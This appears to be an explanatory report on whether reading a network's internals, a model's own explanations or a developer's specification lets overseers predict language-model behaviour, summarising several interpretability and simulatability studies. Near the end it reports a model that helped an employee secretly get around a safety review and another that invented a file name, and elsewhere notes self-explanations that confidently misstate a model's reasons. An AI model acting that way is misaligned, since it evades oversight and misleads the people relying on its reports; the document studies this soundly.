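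In the middle row, a program combined the five statistics, which include the largest share of attention and the average position it falls on. The program didn't use the idea of a violation, yet it predicted about as well as the sign people can understand. The inside of the network held useful information, but the prediction didn't depend on anyone understanding it.

These figures also concern which rule a network mostly follows, not its answer to a particular string. If a network has a hierarchical head and rejects 60 per cent of the new strings, the head counts as having predicted the rule correctly, but someone who knows only that the network has such a head can't predict whether it will accept or reject the string )( .

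In a second experiment, the researchers studied 79 larger networks, each with about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into questions. In the training examples, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

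Here the sign was a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in most familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 per cent favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. Those that did made up 85 per cent of all the networks favouring that rule, which implies a total of about 53 out of 79. Someone who always guessed that rule would therefore be right about 67 per cent of the time, and someone who went by the head about 72 per cent, so reading the attention helped only a little.

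### Signs that work against the rule they predict

The hierarchical heads in the bracket networks came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend most to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were far more common, attend most to violations if the string's last position is a violation, and to non-violations otherwise.

Li and colleagues ablated the heads to see whether they produced the nesting behaviour. Networks with heads that detected violations on the new strings rejected fewer of those strings after ablation, as expected if the heads supported the nesting rule. Networks with heads that matched signs on the new strings rejected more of them after ablation, so these heads had been reducing the nesting behaviour even though their presence indicated it.

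That result depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. When they sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster would have seen, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The difference arises partly because some heads change type on new strings. Every new string ends with equal totals, so a sign-matching head should favour the positions that are not violations. But a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. Someone who had accurately described such a head on familiar strings would have predicted its attention on new ones wrongly, even if they were right about the network's rule.

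Ablation on familiar strings didn't show which heads would matter on the new strings, either. It lowered accuracy on the familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on the new ones. The researchers suggest that a network may contain backup parts that take over on familiar data and become unreliable on other data.

A group of 18 one-layer networks presents a harder problem. On new strings they answered yes if the first bracket was an opening one and no if it wasn't:

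| String | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) familiar | yes | yes | yes |
|)) familiar | no | no | yes |
|)( new | yes | no | yes |
| )(() new | yes | no | no |

No network used this rule on familiar strings, where it would score only about 75 per cent because it would accept half of the strings it should reject. All 18 networks had trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues think the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a reader who correctly worked out how such a network handles familiar strings would still predict the wrong answers for new ones.

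### Predicting a system without finding its causes

Researchers usually judge an account of how a network works by whether it gets the causes right. If disabling a part of the network doesn't have the effect the account implies, they reject the account. Li and colleagues propose judging it by whether it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. They compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. An anaesthetist could use hair colour to help predict the dose a patient needs, even though changing the hair colour wouldn't change that dose. Philosophers of science call this position instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe hidden causes correctly.

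A sign of this kind has two weaknesses for an overseer. First, Li and colleagues confirmed that hierarchical heads are correlated with nesting by testing many networks on the new strings, but an overseer may have only one network and no list of the situations that matter. With such a list, it would be simpler to test the network directly. Second, the sign doesn't show how to repair the network. Someone who tried to get rid of nesting by removing the heads that matched the sign would have strengthened nesting instead.

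### Checking whether a model still uses its usual method

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this conclusion. The researchers found that the best internal signs of whether a language model will answer correctly are the ones that cause its answers. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

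One task asks a model whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research found that a model can solve it with two checks, one for each limit. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10 and the item costs $7, so the right answer is yes. To locate the check on the upper limit, researchers copy part of the model's internal state from a run with a $12 item into the run with the $7 item. If the answer changes to no, that part contains the result of the check.

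Huang and colleagues then used the located parts to predict whether answers to new inputs would be right. Their method of counterfactual simulation, which differs from the test of human readers with the same name, works like this:

1. Run the model on the new input and copy out the part that carries the check.
2. Insert it into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Work out what answer each run should now give if the model is using its usual method, and count how often it gives that answer.

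If the answers usually match, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is right. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a simple classifier on familiar inputs to recognise the value of the check, such as "over the limit" or "under the limit". If the classifier has low confidence on a new input, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

The other four tasks were to pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer. The table gives the AUC for one change per task, on test sets in which half of the model's answers were right. "Confidence" is the best of four measures based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The "ordinary probe"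 is a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| City's country, all examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
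| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed tasks. Its lead was large where researchers knew the model's method well and small for the exam questions, where they knew only how the model picks an option from a list. Value probing often did worse than confidence.

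The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.627 when the currency sign changed, so success on familiar data can mislead. A similar probe trained on the parts that carry the checks also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from testing what those parts do in other runs, not just from looking in the right place.

An overseer using this method has to run the model on the new input, so they can flag a doubtful answer before anyone acts on it but can't predict which kinds of input will cause trouble. The method also requires a known procedure for the task and a clear standard of correctness, and nobody has these for most of what language models do.

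The two studies are compatible. Huang and colleagues compared signs within one model to judge single answers, while Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned. Li and colleagues also say their bracket networks show that a split between prediction and cause can happen, not that it is a general law.

### Failures that a mechanism suggested

A better test of foresight is whether researchers who understand a mechanism can name a new input that will break it. Anthropic researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model, in a study of how it decides where to break a line of text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked with text in which every line stays within a fixed width. The model receives tokens and never sees the page, so it has to work out the width from earlier lines. They found that the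 model estimates:

1. how many characters the current line has used, and how wide earlier lines were;
2. how many characters remain;
3. whether the likely next word fits.

In the main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the last line has reached 42. It has room for "tin" but not for "aluminum", so the model predicts a line break before "aluminum".

Some of the heads involved look from one line break back to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues tested these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes look back to @@ instead. Programmers' records of changes to code use @@ as a divider, and a count of characters might sensibly restart there. The researchers suspected that @@ would upset the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it in the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The heads split their attention between the line break and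 the @@, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

Any odd pair of characters might have done the same, so the researchers tried 180 pairs. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted that prediction badly, and most of these also looked like pieces of code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to do more damage, which supports the explanation. The researchers did predict the original pair's effect before testing it, but they got the idea from watching the heads on other text rather than from the counting method alone.

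OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a similar prediction about networks they had designed to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do a given task. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks.

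One circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It detects opening square brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In the invented figures below, the threshold is 0.05:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
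| Single list | 1 | 30 | 0.033 | one bracket, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 30 | 0.067 | two brackets, correct |
| Single list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 36 | 0.083 | two brackets, wrong |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 60 | 0.033 | one bracket, wrong |

Anyone who knows that the circuit takes an average can foresee the last two mistakes. Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input on their model, and it failed as they expected. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, so reading a sparse network revealed a weakness in networks that nobody had read. The pneumonia researchers made the same kind of inference about their neural network but never tested it.

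These cases show that people who know a mechanism can use it to make a specific, correct prediction. Neither team reports how many of its predictions failed, so we can't tell how often this works. As in the Pong case, the predictions came from experts who had studied the system, not from people new to it.

### From a mechanism to a proof

A proof can rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried, which a list of successful predictions can't do. For the bracket networks, a computer could produce such a proof by testing all of the roughly 1.5 trillion strings of even length with up to 40 brackets. At a million strings a second, this would take 17 days, but it would take about 47 years if strings could be ten brackets longer.

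Knowing the mechanism can shorten a proof because one argument covers many inputs. Suppose the averaging circuit were the whole network. It would predict two closing brackets exactly when k/n is greater than t, where k is the number of opening brackets, n is the number of tokens and t is a threshold. A list inside a list has two opening brackets, so the network would get the ending of every such list wrong whenever n is at least 2/t, which is 40 tokens if t is 0.05.

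The proof must also cover the larger network around the circuit. To show that a circuit can do its task alone, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside it at its average activity, which they acknowledge is an imperfect check. On an unusual input, the other parts may be far from average. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and each of 1,000 other parts can change that lead by up to 0.01. In tests these changes may mostly cancel out, but in the worst case they add up to 10 points and reverse the answer. The proof therefore fails until someone also works out what limits those parts. A description can be complete enough to predict typical behaviour but not to guarantee anything.

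### How far this reaches in large models

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. They conclude that the method can't produce readable versions of the most capable models or fully explain existing ones.

Ordinary networks remain much harder to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that the same isn't true of ordinary models. One difficulty is that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even in sparse models, someone who could explain every weight would still have to work out what the weights do together. People found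 that step hard with much shorter rules.

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that researchers can work out a mechanism in a large commercial model without making the model sparse. But explaining one minor skill took a detailed investigation, and Gurnee and colleagues left some of it unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. They chose a skill that the model performs consistently well, and they think such skills are more likely to have clear mechanisms. The mechanisms may be less clear for rare and inconsistent behaviour, which is what an overseer worries about most.

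Labels for the parts of a network can also be wrong in ways that familiar data don't reveal. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. On such data, a part that responds to "doctor" would look the same as one that responds to "man". A reader who labelled it "doctor" would conclude that the model infers sex from profession, while one who labelled it "man" would see no bias. Only a text about a female doctor or a man in another job could show which label was right. They add that changing a labelled part often affects several behaviours and may have different effects on similar inputs.

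Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower goal of building a sparse copy of a large model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. In an early trial, they linked a sparse model to a small ordinary one. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a piece of text with the other type. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Even if a sparse copy worked well, its readers would need to know whether it still matched the original on unfamiliar inputs. The simplified models that Friedman and colleagues studied often failed to match the originals on such inputs.

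## Do a language model's explanations or written instructions let people predict it?

Developers train a large language model to continue text, then adjust it towards answers that people or other programs rate highly. Its behaviour comes from the billions of weights that this training produces. Researchers can so far read only fragments of the resulting network, and no short list of rules covers the rest. Someone who wants to know what the model will do can still read two texts in ordinary language, the model's own explanation of an answer and the developer's specification of how the model should behave.

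A language model produces an explanation of its answer the way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not match what led to the answer. A written specification describes what the developer wants the model to do, and training may not achieve it. Neither text is the program that the computer runs, but either could still help people predict what the model will do. Researchers have measured how much explanations help.

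### Testing an explanation by prediction

Suppose a language model advises a bank to refuse a loan to someone with a low income and two missed payments, and gives the missed payments as its reason. Someone who has read this explanation would expect the model to approve the same person with no missed payments, while someone who hasn't might think the low income was enough for a refusal. Researchers measure this difference by counterfactual simulation, the test that Hase and Bansal ran with people. A predictor sees the original question and answer and guesses how the model will answer a changed question, first without the explanation and then with it.

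The predictor can be a person, but it is usually another language model, because collecting thousands of guesses from people is expensive.

The simplest result is the difference between the two accuracies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

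If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent, they close a fifth of the 30-point gap to perfect accuracy. A rise from 90 to 92 per cent also closes a fifth. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor. This measure is unstable when the predictor is already nearly perfect, since at 98 per cent a single point is half the gap. It also doesn't show how often the predictor is still wrong, which is 24 per cent of the time in the first example.

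### Decisions based on a few listed facts

The most favourable result came in February 2026, when Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two-answer questions from seven datasets. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, or which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. Each question was paired with a changed one. Except in the moral dilemmas, the changed question was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. Five language models made the predictions, on 7,000 pairs.

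Explanations made the predictors more accurate for all 18 models, closing between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. For GPT-5.2, their accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, closing about 35 per cent of the gap.

Predictors got most of this benefit even when a different model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. These replacements closed 28 to 33 per cent of the gap, while the models' own explanations closed 30 to 36 per cent. The difference was consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that an observer cannot see. But the difference was small, so predictors seem to have gained mainly from reading any sensible account of how the answer could follow from the facts.

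Explanations also led the predictors to wrongly expect a change in the model's answer less often. When the answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation expected it to change in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, they did so in 12 to 20 per cent. People who don't tend to make this mistake might gain less from explanations.

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, four men would die if a car drove straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. Anyone who believed this would expect it to drive on again with the men and women swapped, but it chose to swerve. Explanations closed only 6 per cent of the gap on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43 per cent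 on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30 per cent.

The gain also shrank as the changed question differed more from the original. The researchers tested this with one model, Qwen3-32B, by letting the two questions differ in up to one, three or five facts. Even a change of five facts is modest compared with the new situations that worry an overseer.

### Twenty-eight people

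Only one of the year's main studies tested people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The researchers changed the questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

The volunteers were right 61.4 per cent of the time without the explanation and 63.4 per cent with it, which closes about 5 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. Each figure is based on 700 predictions, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point difference. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but accuracy did not rise for two of the seven kinds of changed question. Even so, the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

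Their written reasons help explain this. An explanation was useful when it contained a general criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes, though, a persuasive detail misled people. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models that did the same task on a larger set of questions gained far more, about 15 points for a strong predictor and 31 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. A large gain for a model predictor is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit. All the other results here come from model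 predictors.

### Reasoning, key sentences and key words

Some kinds of explanation are more useful than others. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same passage of text. Three small language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their exact answers.

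Step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote before answering raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points. A justification written after the answer, which is what a user typically gets by asking "why?", raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points. The most influential words on their own made almost no difference. When another model turned the most influential evidence into a fluent sentence, accuracy rose by only about two points, so fluent wording did not make up for missing information.

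Some of the benefit of reading a model's reasoning comes from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama 3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18 points when it was predicting the other two models. In one example, the changed question is when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The reasoning already includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention any such office, so the predictor hardly needs to understand the model.

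Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose finished explanations, averaging 135 words, helped predictors more than their raw reasoning, averaging 722 words. Different tasks may explain the different results. Reasoning about a passage covers details that the next question may ask about, but a predictor who already has a patient's details mainly needs to know which ones affected the model's answer.

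### Behaviour that nobody expected

An overseer worries more about strange answers than ordinary ones. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a test from surprising behaviour. They ran language models on real users' requests, 30 times each, and had another model flag anything unexpected. An AI agent then edited the request, one feature at a time where possible, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

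In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made this error in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied more on the names "max" and "min" than on the arithmetic.

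Karvonen and colleagues then asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behaviour. Five predictors, ranging from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. They did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. In separate tests on Gemma and Qwen3-8B, three tools that read the network's internal activity did not help either.

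After the two Qwen models were trained on explanations that experiments had supported, their new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Even a model's reasoning can leave out a factor that strongly affects its choice. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. Someone who read the reasoning would have expected the model to pick a famous show wherever it appeared on the list.

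Asking the model a narrower question worked better. The researchers trained both Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversation. Further tests with Qwen3-8B and a Llama model showed no sign of special self-knowledge, because each model could learn to predict the other as well as the other could predict itself. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer who can name the edit could also try it.

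### Predictors that can do without the explanation

A model predictor may score well for a reason unrelated to explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), using programs that classify text, for example by sorting biographies by profession. The explanations came from outside methods rather than from the programs themselves.

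The researchers chose test cases so that the program had classified half of them wrongly. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore match the program 50 per cent of the time. Yet predictors that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

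The predictors seem to have misread some of the same texts as the program. Adding explanations changed their scores only slightly and didn't improve the scores of one of the four predictors. Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solved the task themselves, but stress that this doesn't prove they didn't use the explanations.

Replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" stops a predictor from relying on the names, but it creates a different problem. An explanation that only links Class 0 with the word "surgeon" then outscores every genuine explanation, even though it doesn't describe how the program chooses a class.

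Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the explanation, so a predictor's own skill doesn't count as a gain. This comparison doesn't show whether the explanation taught the predictor about the model or just helped with the task. Their experiment with borrowed explanations helps distinguish the two.

### What could reconcile the studies

| Study (2026) | Model explained | Predictor | Effect of the explanation |
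|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | GPT-4 | 28 people | 61.4% → 63.4% correct |
| Mayne and colleagues, February | 18 models | 5 models | closed 11–37% of the gap |
| Hong and Roth, June | 3 small models | GPT-5-mini | +18 to +24 points from reasoning, +3 to +4.5 from later justifications |
| Karvonen and colleagues, August | 2 Qwen models | 5 models | no improvement |
| Poché and colleagues, September | text classifiers | 4 models | small gains with 3 of the 4 |

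The February and August results concern different behaviour, so they need not conflict. A question about a patient lists a few facts, and a useful explanation only has to identify which of them affected the answer. In an open-ended request, almost anything can affect the response, including the name of an input or the order of a list. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference. They also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so their test concentrates on cases where a sensible-sounding explanation is most likely to be wrong.

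Weaker predictors also gained more in both the January and February studies, since a strong predictor can already foresee much of the behaviour without help. That doesn't explain why people gained so little in the January study, where they were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time and had plenty of room to improve. They may have found the explanations harder to apply than the models did, or GPT-4's explanations may have been worse than those of newer models. We can't yet tell, because none of these studies gave people a current model's explanations.

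On this evidence, a model's explanation can help people predict its answer to an ordinary question close to the one it explains. It is a poor guide to unusual behaviour, and readers can't rely on their confidence to tell the two situations apart.

### What people infer from past answers

Most users judge what a model can do by trying it on a few questions rather than by studying explanations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. People saw how a model had done on one question and judged whether it would get another one right. Their judgments were regular enough for a program to predict, but often didn't match the models' abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose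 to trust them with.

In a made-up example, people trust a weak model with 100 questions, and it gets 95 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they trust it with 300, and it gets 270 right. If a right answer gains one point and a mistake loses ten, the weak model scores 95 − 50 = 45 points and the stronger one scores 270 − 300 = −30.

Those models are now old, but the August study contains a newer case of the same kind. In it, Gemma worked through each step of the random-number function correctly but then gave the wrong range. Someone who had checked the steps would naturally have trusted the conclusion.

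### Rules or judgement

A developer's specification might help people predict a model's behavior better, because it covers many situations in advance. Two examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its most basic rules, but businesses that build on the model, and then users, can change many of its defaults. OpenAI gives specific instructions because broad goals, such as being helpful and preventing harm, can conflict and don't settle what to do in a particular case. The ranking helps a reader predict what the model will do. If a business limits a cooking assistant to questions about food and a user tells it to ignore that limit, the reader can expect the limit to hold. But the model is also supposed to consider the intention behind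 an instruction, so if the user reports a kitchen fire, the reader has to predict the model's judgement as well.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. It acknowledges in its constitution that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to identify. But it argues that rules often fail to cover new situations and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, for cases where a mistake would be so harmful that predictability matters most.

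Anthropic also suggests that a model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. It could then behave defensively in conversations the rule doesn't cover. If this is right, a reader can understand a rule perfectly and still not foresee what else a model will learn from being trained on it.

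Judgement is sometimes predictable. People often predict what a friend will do without knowing any rule the friend follows, because they know what the friend cares about. Readers can predict a language model's behaviour this way only if its values match the stated ones and it weighs them roughly as they would.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Some disagreement is natural because the companies have different specifications. But the researchers also checked OpenAI's models against the company's own Model Spec, and frequent violations were several times as common on the requests where the models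 disagreed most. They traced many disagreements to principles that contradicted each other or could reasonably be read in more than one way.

The researchers set out to find hard cases, so the total doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. But the cases do show that reading a specification isn't enough when two principles apply and the text doesn't rank them. A careful reader can then narrow the model's response to two or three possibilities but can't tell which one it will give.

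### Why an instruction is not a mechanism

When a warehouse cart's program contains the line "if the distance is under five metres, brake", the computer executes that line. A sentence in a language model's specification affects behaviour indirectly. Developers use it to write or grade example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights then produce the behaviour, whether or not the model is shown the sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect.

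Developers and businesses can also put instructions in the text that the model receives before a conversation. These instructions are inputs, like sensor readings, and the weights still determine what the model does with them. Karvonen and colleagues found instructions with effects that few readers would have predicted. One model invented a file name when it needed a file that the user hadn't supplied. It did this because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigation traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

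An instruction is therefore evidence of how a model will behave, and its strength depends on how often the model has followed that instruction in tests. Those results apply only to conversations similar to the ones tested, so in an unfamiliar conversation the reader knows the instruction but has no reliable estimate of how often the model will follow it.

A published specification still helps people who test models, because they can compare a model's behaviour with it. If a cooking assistant starts giving medical advice, testers can look up whether the developer intended to allow that, and report a fault if not.
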